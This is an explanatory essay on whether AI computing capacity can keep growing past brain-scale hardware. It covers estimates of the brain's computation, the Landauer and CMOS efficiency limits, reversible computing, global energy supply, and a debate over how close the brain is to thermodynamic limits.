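# Will computing capacity keep growing beyond brain-scale hardware, and what follows if its limits are unknown?

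## What brain-scale hardware means and where machines stand

Computing capacity, or compute, is the amount of calculation that one or more machines can do. Developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialized chips, and they have mostly made these systems more capable by using more chips for longer. The human brain is a common yardstick for compute. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known AI forecasts on when available hardware would match a brain, and by several common estimates it already does. Nobody knows how far beyond that point compute can grow. This matters because some governments now use the compute used to train a model to decide which developers have extra legal duties, and because a large stock of hardware could let AI systems improve suddenly once someone finds a better way to use it.

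Any answer depends on what "brain-scale" means. The term has several senses, and a machine can match the brain in one but fall far short in another.

### Units

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and FLOP/J is the number per joule of energy. Since a watt is one joule per second, dividing a machine's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its FLOP/J. Compute can also mean a total, so a model's training compute is all the FLOP used to train it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by many orders of magnitude.

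A FLOP figure means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. The same chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100, a widely used AI chip, give a peak of 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits. The peak is about 10^15 at 16 bits and about 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits. The advertised 16-bit and 8-bit rates are twice as high because they assume the chip can use a shortcut for data with many zeros, which most programs cannot do. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, and 10^15 FLOP/s is a convenient round value for one H100 at 16 bits.

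### Three measures of brain scale

Arithmetic rate is the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does. The brain does not work in FLOP, so people have to estimate this number. A common estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak of a single H100. Large data centers hold hundreds of thousands of such chips, and machines passed the brain on this measure some time ago.

Hardware can also be compared with the brain by its number of parts. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that signal by brief electrical pulses called spikes, and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections across which the signals pass. Chips that build artificial neurons into their circuits remain far short of these numbers. Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories, has about 1 percent as many neurons as the brain, based on the count in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons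 and colleagues, 2025).

Conventional computers can represent far more neurons in software, but the count alone proves little. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes an early case. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days to compute, and the program had to regenerate the connections whenever it needed them because it had no room to store them. In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran a human-scale model on 14,000 graphics processors, also with much simplified biology.

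The last measure is work per joule. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 can draw 700. Most estimates put machines behind the brain on this measure, but the size of the gap depends on the arithmetic rate assumed for the brain.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Much therefore depends on the estimate of 10^15. Its fullest defense is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked what rate of computation would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He estimated this rate by four methods and set out the arithmetic of each in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

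Carlsmith puts most weight on modeling the brain's mechanisms. A process inside a cell affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out most of the chemistry. He assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, a lower rate than many earlier estimates used. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of one spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. Modeling the spikes' effects therefore takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which adds an amount in the same range.

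The result assumes that learning does not take much more computation than ordinary signaling, and that the brain's other signaling mechanisms, such as slow chemical messengers and cells other than neurons, add little to the total. Carlsmith argues that these mechanisms are slower, less spatially precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to performance. Some evidence suggests a higher figure. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron, and running such a demanding model for every neuron in the brain could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and redundant, so modeling each of them may be wasteful, and because the brain evolved under limits on volume, energy and growth that engineers do not share. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, but concedes that the way he found his experts may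 have favored people sympathetic to low numbers.

The functional method compares a part of the brain with an algorithm that does the same job, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's edge and motion detection takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Deep networks that predict its actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain, so the two sets of estimates together span eight orders of magnitude.

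An estimate based on the visual cortex gives a narrower range but rests on looser assumptions. A network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify an image, and people can recognize about ten images per second, so the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their pace. If people use 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity for this task, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain's, and fully human accuracy would take 100 times more computation, then the whole brain's capacity is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs here "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

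The brain's energy use suggests a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Ordinary FLOP erase information, and erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight. This limit applies to the brain only if its operations resemble FLOP, which they don't have to. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing power than this, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't, but he does not consider the argument conclusive.

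The communication method estimates the brain's computing capacity from the traffic between neurons. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the research group AI Impacts treats each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network and compares the brain's steps per second with those of supercomputers. If brains balanced communication and arithmetic as supercomputers do, the brain would run at roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is no particular reason to expect the same balance, and Carlsmith did not vet the figures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rough comparison with the V100, a 2017-era chip, which pointed to 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

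Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent. He acknowledges that these probabilities are his own judgments rather than measurements.

### Estimates that copy the brain in detail

Sandberg and Bostrom had arrived at much larger numbers twelve years earlier because they were asking about something else. An emulation, in their sense, has to reproduce the brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, and the cost depends on the level. Their method multiplies the number of things to track by the operations for each update and the updates per second:

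- A network of spiking neurons, with 10^15 connections and 1,000 updates per second, takes 10^18 FLOP/s. (The factors in their table actually multiply to 10^19; the printed total is 10^18, and later writers have repeated it.)
- A model of the electrical behavior inside neurons divides them into 10^15 compartments. With 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates per second, it takes 10^22.
- A model that also follows 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments takes 10^25.

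Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered these three levels the most plausible. The table also gives a lower estimate, 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model that treats whole populations of neurons as single units, and higher ones, up to 10^43 for a model of single molecules.

The two reports count computation differently even where they describe similar biology. The roadmap's spiking network updates every connection a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most about once per second. This accounts for a difference of about three orders of magnitude. Engineers can build emulation software either way, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that computing only when a spike occurs could reduce the computation needed for emulation by a few orders of magnitude, though the saving is smaller in dense, highly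 active networks.

Recent work has not narrowed the range much. Zanichelli and colleagues revisited the roadmap in 2025 and judged the requirements still "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They worked out two cases for the human brain, one with very simple spiking neurons and one with five electrical compartments per neuron and synapses whose strength varies over short periods. Both would need a large cluster, though one within reach of the largest AI systems. Neither case is an upper bound, because both leave out the long-term synaptic changes that the emulated brain would need to form new memories.

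*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's capacity at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 6.24 × 10^18 when calculated from its storage capacity. The first range assumes that neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. Real neurons average perhaps one spike per second or less, so that range describes the peak capacity of the model's hardware and is weak evidence about what the brain does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, in the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17, but says the question has "no canonical answer". It uses the brain as a convenient reference unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind.

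### The largest data center, counted in brains

The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, it has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. How many brains this equals depends on the estimate used for one brain's computing capacity.

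| Estimate for one brain (FLOP/s) | Basis | Brains in 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end of mechanistic range | 150 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, central figure | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end of mechanistic range | 15,000 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 1,500 |
| 10^22 | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | about one seventh |
| 10^25 | Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | about 1/6,700 |

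Uncertainty about the data center is small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the H100-equivalent at 8 bits, which would put the site's peak at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so the choice of precision changes the result by a factor of two. Epoch AI often has to infer a site's chips from its power supply, and it expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Real programs also run below the peak rate. The peak of this one site is above 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's abilities would take more than 10^21.

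Machines compare less well on energy. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. An H100 at 700 watts achieves about 1.4 × 10^12, which is 35 times worse, or about 18 times worse counting 8-bit operations. Colossus 2 as a whole is about as efficient as a single chip. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, excluding cooling, or some 630 watts for each of its 1.5 million nominal brains.

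That gap depends on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. If 10^13 is right, the brain achieves 5 × 10^11 FLOP/J and the H100 is already almost three times more efficient. At 10^17, the brain is about 3,500 times more efficient. At 10^22, the comparison no longer makes sense, because not even an ideal conventional computer could perform that many FLOP/s on 20 watts. A figure that large describes the computation a digital computer would need to imitate the brain's physics, and there is no reason to think the brain itself performs that much arithmetic.

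### What the arithmetic rate leaves out

Matching the brain's rate of computation does not by itself give a computer the brain's abilities. Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10^15 FLOP/s in May 2008, but nobody produced a human-level AI on it because the software was missing. Developers now create AI software largely by training it, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but needed about 10^19, a billion times more, to train. Hardware that could run a system as capable as a person may therefore be available long before anyone can afford to train such a system or knows how to.

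Memory is another constraint, and Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough of it. In the roadmap, a spiking model of the brain takes 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, or 8 × 10^15 bytes, which would fill 100,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. The model's arithmetic, at 10^18 FLOP/s, would need only 1,000. If every H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 had 80 gigabytes, a simplification because newer chips differ, the site could hold about 15 of these models in memory, though its arithmetic rate would be enough for 1,500. The links between chips can be an even tighter constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and interconnect speed, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. For emulation as a whole, the report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), ranks a shortage of good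 experimental data as a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms.

A machine may not need to match the brain's computing rate to do what the brain does. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists to study. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Likewise, the way to do the brain's work with the least computation may look nothing like the brain. The engineer K. Eric Drexler compared specific AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that machines running at 10^15 FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. However, his comparisons cover narrow tasks, and extending them to everything a person can do requires assuming that the remaining tasks need no more computation.

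## Physical limits on the energy cost of computing

A data center's computing capacity depends on how much power it draws and how much computation it gets from each joule. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat that ordinary computing must release, and by the usual estimate today's chips release millions of times more. Their transistors will probably never come near the minimum, but a different way of computing could in principle go below it.

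### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before.

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 therefore has entropy k ln 2. Erasing the bit leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so erasing the bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

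At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and kT ln 2 is about 3 × 10^-21. One joule is therefore enough for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.

In *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) illustrate erasure with a single particle in a cylinder. The particle represents a 1 when it is in the top half and a 0 when it is in the bottom half. A piston erases the bit by squeezing the space down to the bottom half, and the work it does leaves as heat. Letting the space expand again recovers all of that work if the piston moves slowly enough, but some of the work is permanently lost if it moves too fast. Present computers are like a very fast piston, and nearly all the heat they release is unrecoverable.

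The minimum heat released by erasing a bit also depends on how predictable the bit is. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has less than half the entropy of a random bit, so the minimum heat is also less than half as much.

Cooling a computer does not get around the limit, even though the limit is proportional to temperature. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum is about 71 times lower than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into a warm room, and even a perfect one needs about 70 joules of work for each joule it removes. This brings the minimum total energy back to exactly kT ln 2 at room temperature.

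Single devices can already work close to the Landauer limit. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, back and forth between two positions that could represent 0 and 1. At 4.2 kelvin, the work per cycle was as low as four times the limit for that temperature. They did not erase a bit in the experiment, but estimated from numerical analysis that erasure would take less than ten times the limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, points out that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

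### From erased bits to FLOP

Converting the Landauer limit into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note from the research organization Forethought, estimates about ten for 8-bit arithmetic. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a little more. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by ten gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought takes present efficiency to be about 10^13 FLOP/J, so it could improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit.

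Ten erasures is a guess, and the true minimum could be lower. According to *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026), the exponent bits of neural network weights have low entropy, so erasing them takes less energy than erasing random bits. A chip could also avoid some erasures by keeping its inputs. Neural networks mostly multiply a weight by an input and add the product to a running total. With the weight and the input still stored, the chip can subtract their product from the new total to recover the old one, so the step loses no information apart from rounding.

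Real circuits, however, erase more bits than their inputs and outputs suggest, because they build each multiplication out of many small gates that each discard information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each of these 28 parts loses about one bit, a multiplication erases about 28 bits. An 8-bit multiplier has roughly four times as many parts and would erase more than 100 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

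Random thermal motion would keep flipping a bit held in place by only kT ln 2 of energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. If a machine lost that much energy at each of the ten erasures per FLOP that Forethought assumes, its ceiling would be 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, and the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5. Forethought's figure is therefore optimistic for computers that erase information in the ordinary way.

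### How far conventional chips can go

Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a silicon technology that represents 0s and 1s as voltages. Each time a CMOS circuit changes a bit, it charges or discharges transistors and the wires between them, and almost all of the stored energy becomes heat. Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce these losses without changing the basic design.

The energy lost in the transistors per FLOP is the energy per switch times the number of switches per FLOP. The model uses a range of between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. Its minimum of 30 switches per FLOP is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at a time. Its maximum of 3,000 includes control circuits and other overhead. If transistors were the only source of loss, a chip could reach between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

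Wires may use more energy than transistors in modern chips. The loss per FLOP is C × L × N × V^2, where C is the capacitance per meter of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per meter has barely changed in 15 years. The model still allows for a tenfold reduction. With wires 12.5 to 190 nanometers long and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6, the wires alone would limit a chip to somewhere between about 2 × 10^13 and 10^19 FLOP/J. (The paper prints the upper end as 1.3 × 10^18, but its factors multiply to 1.3 × 10^19.)

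In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage it passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that the error correction needed would cancel the energy savings, so they use 0.1 volts as the practical minimum. Charging a wire to 0.1 volts takes almost eight times as much energy as charging it to 0.036 volts.

The third loss is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage with an older type of transistor, but only about 0.01 watts with the newer FinFET design, whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. The model therefore leaves leakage out.

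Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits. Multiplication circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 16 bits, about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. In their summary, they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times the efficiency of chips at that time. They also estimate a 50 percent chance that improvement stops before reaching about 200 times, but this probability depends on the ranges they chose.

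The estimate may be too optimistic, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. In the chips the paper surveys, fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit FLOP. But the model also excludes analog chips and chips that compute inside their memory, which might avoid some of this energy use.

Newer chips have only slightly narrowed the gap to the physical limit. NVIDIA's B200, introduced in 2024, has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and draws up to 1,000 watts. That is about 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or 1.6 times the H100's efficiency, and the remaining gap is a factor of about 130. At 4 bits, the B200 reaches about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/J. This is about six times the H100's 16-bit figure, but a factor of four comes from using shorter numbers.

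The table compares efficiencies at 8 bits. The CMOS limit there is a quarter of the 4-bit limit.

| | FLOP/J at 8 bits | Multiple of H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1 |
| B200 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 1.6 |
| CMOS limit, central estimate | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 400 |
| Landauer limit, 100 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^18 | about 1 million |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 | about 10 million |

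The CMOS limit in this table is about 400 times the H100's efficiency, rather than 207 times, because the model assumes that going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the energy per operation by a factor of four, while the H100 only doubles its speed. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement therefore depend on the precision, even when it is the same for the limit and the H100.

Conventional chips are still improving. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM announced a new manufacturing process that is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its predecessor and could reach the market within five years. Ten successive improvements of that size would multiply efficiency by about 200. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the efficiency of graphics processors, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

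### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information, which it can avoid doing. Ordinary addition loses information because someone who sees only the answer 4 cannot tell whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Landauer thought this impractical because a record of every step would soon fill the memory. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the record without erasing it. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) explains that the computer runs the calculation forward, saves the answer, then runs the calculation backward until the memory is as it was at the start.

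Running everything backward roughly doubles the time, and the computer has to store the record until it does so. In Bennett's original method, the extra memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a long calculation that normally needs little memory would need a great deal. Later methods use less memory but take longer. Condon and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a reversible computer can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory, up to a constant factor. They also point out that a reversible computer usually has to keep its input along with its answer. If it later overwrites old inputs to make room, it still uses the energy that erasure requires.

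Avoiding erasure saves little energy unless the circuits also change. A conventional circuit connects a wire straight to a fixed voltage, and charging the wire wastes ½CV^2 of energy however slowly the circuit runs, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and return the charge to the power supply afterward. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, gives the loss as (RC/T) × CV^2, where R is the wire's resistance and T is the time taken to raise the voltage. If T is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as a conventional one. Slower operation saves more up to a point, but leakage continues for as long as the operation lasts and limits the savings.

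The two ideas depend on each other. Thornton explains that when an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it has no path to return the charge and has to dump it. The energy lost is then CV^2, about a million times kT ln 2, so erasure wastes a serious amount of energy long before a chip gets near the Landauer limit.

Most adiabatic circuits carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also need a power supply whose voltage rises and falls with precise timing, and losses in that supply can cancel out the energy the circuits save. Thornton expects such circuits to suit highly repetitive work better than general-purpose processors.

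AI involves a lot of repetitive arithmetic that many chips can do in parallel, which could make up for the low speed of reversible chips. If energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, ten chips running at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one fast chip with a tenth of the energy. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and estimate that running it at full power for five years would take about $3,000 of electricity. At those prices, replacing one H100 with ten slower chips would save at most $2,700 on electricity but add $270,000 in hardware costs. To be worth buying, reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, save energy without running so slowly, or be used where power is hard to get at any price.

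The most advanced prototype is Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. Kahn (2025) reported in May that, according to Vaire, early tests of its components suggested the technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Simulations also pointed to a 50 percent saving, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in Science News, reports that the chip used about 30 percent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, says Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board energy-recycling power supply.

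A 30 percent saving is smaller than the gain IBM reports from a single new manufacturing process, but Ice River's logic was deliberately simple, and Vaire put most of its effort into the power supply. The website FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The site also cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than conventional ones.

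Recent designs suggest that larger savings are possible. In *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) designed adiabatic gates for a more modern manufacturing process than Ice River's. The best gates use up to 3.83 times less energy than conventional equivalents, and an adder uses up to 5.3 times less. Simulations in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) also showed three kinds of loss that remain in such circuits, including a redundant charging of the output that nobody had reported before.

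Superconducting circuits may come closer to the Landauer limit. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a reversible circuit that loses only about one thirtieth of its energy per clock cycle. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr, 2025) proposes superconducting gates that work reversibly on copies of their inputs, then discard the copies with the minimum energy loss of kT ln 2 per bit. Losses across the whole chip would be about seven times the Landauer limit, excluding the energy for cooling.

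### Limits on speed

Even a perfectly reversible computer could not run infinitely fast. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to at most 2E/πħ changes from one distinguishable state to another per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to an imaginary one-kilogram computer that uses all of its mass as energy. By E = mc^2, it has about 9 × 10^16 joules, so it could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

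These are operations on single bits, so they do not convert directly into FLOP. But even if each FLOP took a million of them, Lloyd's computer would be more than 10^23 times as fast as Colossus 2. It would also be as hot as the inside of a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to build anything like it. This limit is too remote to affect how far AI hardware can grow in practice.

### How much energy is available

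Efficiency limits how much computation is possible per joule, but total computing capacity can also grow by using more energy. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7 × 10^18 joules, according to International Energy Agency figures that Condon and colleagues cite. H100s running at their peak rate could have performed about 2 × 10^30 FLOP with that energy. Ho and colleagues imagine a year-long training run that uses as much energy as the world used from all sources in 2021, on chips at their central estimate of the CMOS efficiency limit. It could perform about 10^35 FLOP, roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Compared with the 2025 calculation, the chips would be about 200 times as efficient and would use about 300 times as much energy.

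Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold, to 10 to 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy available to the economy by another 3,000. Together, these increases would let AI use about 300,000 times as much energy as it does now, or roughly five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits, with collectors in space, would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

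If the 3,000-fold increase applies to the world's total energy use rather than only its electricity, it would require more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Forethought presents these figures as physical limits and sets aside human constraints such as regulation. It also discusses AI systems that design better chips and build more of them, which could help computing reach these limits sooner but would not raise them.

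Forethought's estimates of the energy that could be captured on Earth, combined with its 6.5 orders of magnitude for efficiency, would allow AI to perform about 10^11 to 10^12 times as much computation per year. Using the more cautious CMOS limit gives a factor of 10^7 to 10^8. Actual growth could fall short of both figures, because a machine that thermodynamics permits may never be built if nobody finds a way to make it or can pay for it. For example, Bennett explained how to compute without erasing information in 1973, but the first chip to combine reversible logic with its own energy-recycling power supply came more than fifty years later.

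## Whether the brain is already close to those limits

The brain's distance from the physical limits affects how much further hardware can improve after it matches the brain's efficiency. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best possible machine, a computer that matched it could still improve a millionfold. If the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit, most of the possible improvement has to come before hardware matches the brain. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics processors. At that rate, a millionfold gain would take about 54 years and a tenfold gain about nine.

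In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI could improve itself very fast, put the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, puts it within about one order of magnitude and concludes that progress after parity with the brain would be slower. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offered money for serious checks of Cannell's technical claims, and a long debate followed.

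### Cannell's argument

Random thermal motion can flip a bit, and Cannell gives the chance of an error as e^(-E/kT), where E is the energy used for the bit. At the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2, about 0.018 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature, the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. (One eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 eV the chance is about 2 percent, and at 1 eV it is about 1 in 10^17. A usable bit therefore needs roughly 6 to 56 times the minimum energy.

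Cannell compares a synapse to the part of an artificial neural network that multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight. The synapse does this with an analog signal, whose size depends on how many charged particles cross a membrane. If N particles carry the signal, random variation blurs it by about √N, so it has about √N distinguishable levels. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which takes 256^2, or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication uses about 6,000 eV, or 10^-15 joules. He estimates that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, which would take 0.1 to 1 watt.

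Wiring adds about another watt. Cannell treats a nerve fiber or a metal wire as a chain of tiles about one nanometer long, each of which uses energy to copy a bit to the next. The brain has about 10^18 nanometers of fiber carrying about 10 bits per second, and he uses a figure of 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometer. The total minimum is between 1 and 2 watts. He attributes 10 watts to the brain's computing, which would put it within a factor of ten of the limit.

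### The disputed physics

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a writer using the name DaemonicSigil rejects all three steps. DaemonicSigil argues that holding a reliable bit in place may take far more than the minimum energy, but not all of that energy has to become heat. In principle, the computer can recover everything above kT ln 2 when it erases the bit, however low the error rate has to be. Cannell replies that conventional computers and brains lose all of it, and that recovering it belongs to reversible computing, which hardly anyone works on.

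DaemonicSigil also points out that multiplication doesn't have to be analog. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase 16 bits, which takes at least about 0.3 eV. Cannell's figure is almost 20,000 times higher. Cannell answers that real multipliers need far more parts, and he estimates that a minimal one has about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 segments of wire. This may be too many, since scaling up the 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe gives about 1,200 transistors, of which about 120 switch at a time. At 1 eV per switch, those 120 would use 120 eV, though the wiring would add to that.

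The longest argument was about wires. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, examines ordinary chip wiring and rejects the tile model. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises with it, so no part of the wire holds a separate bit that has to be overwritten.

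Byrnes instead attributes the high losses in real chips to running the wires at the same voltage as the transistors. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Because the loss grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about a million times more energy than they need to. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could in principle remove this excess loss, but Byrnes doubts that manufacturers will manage it soon.

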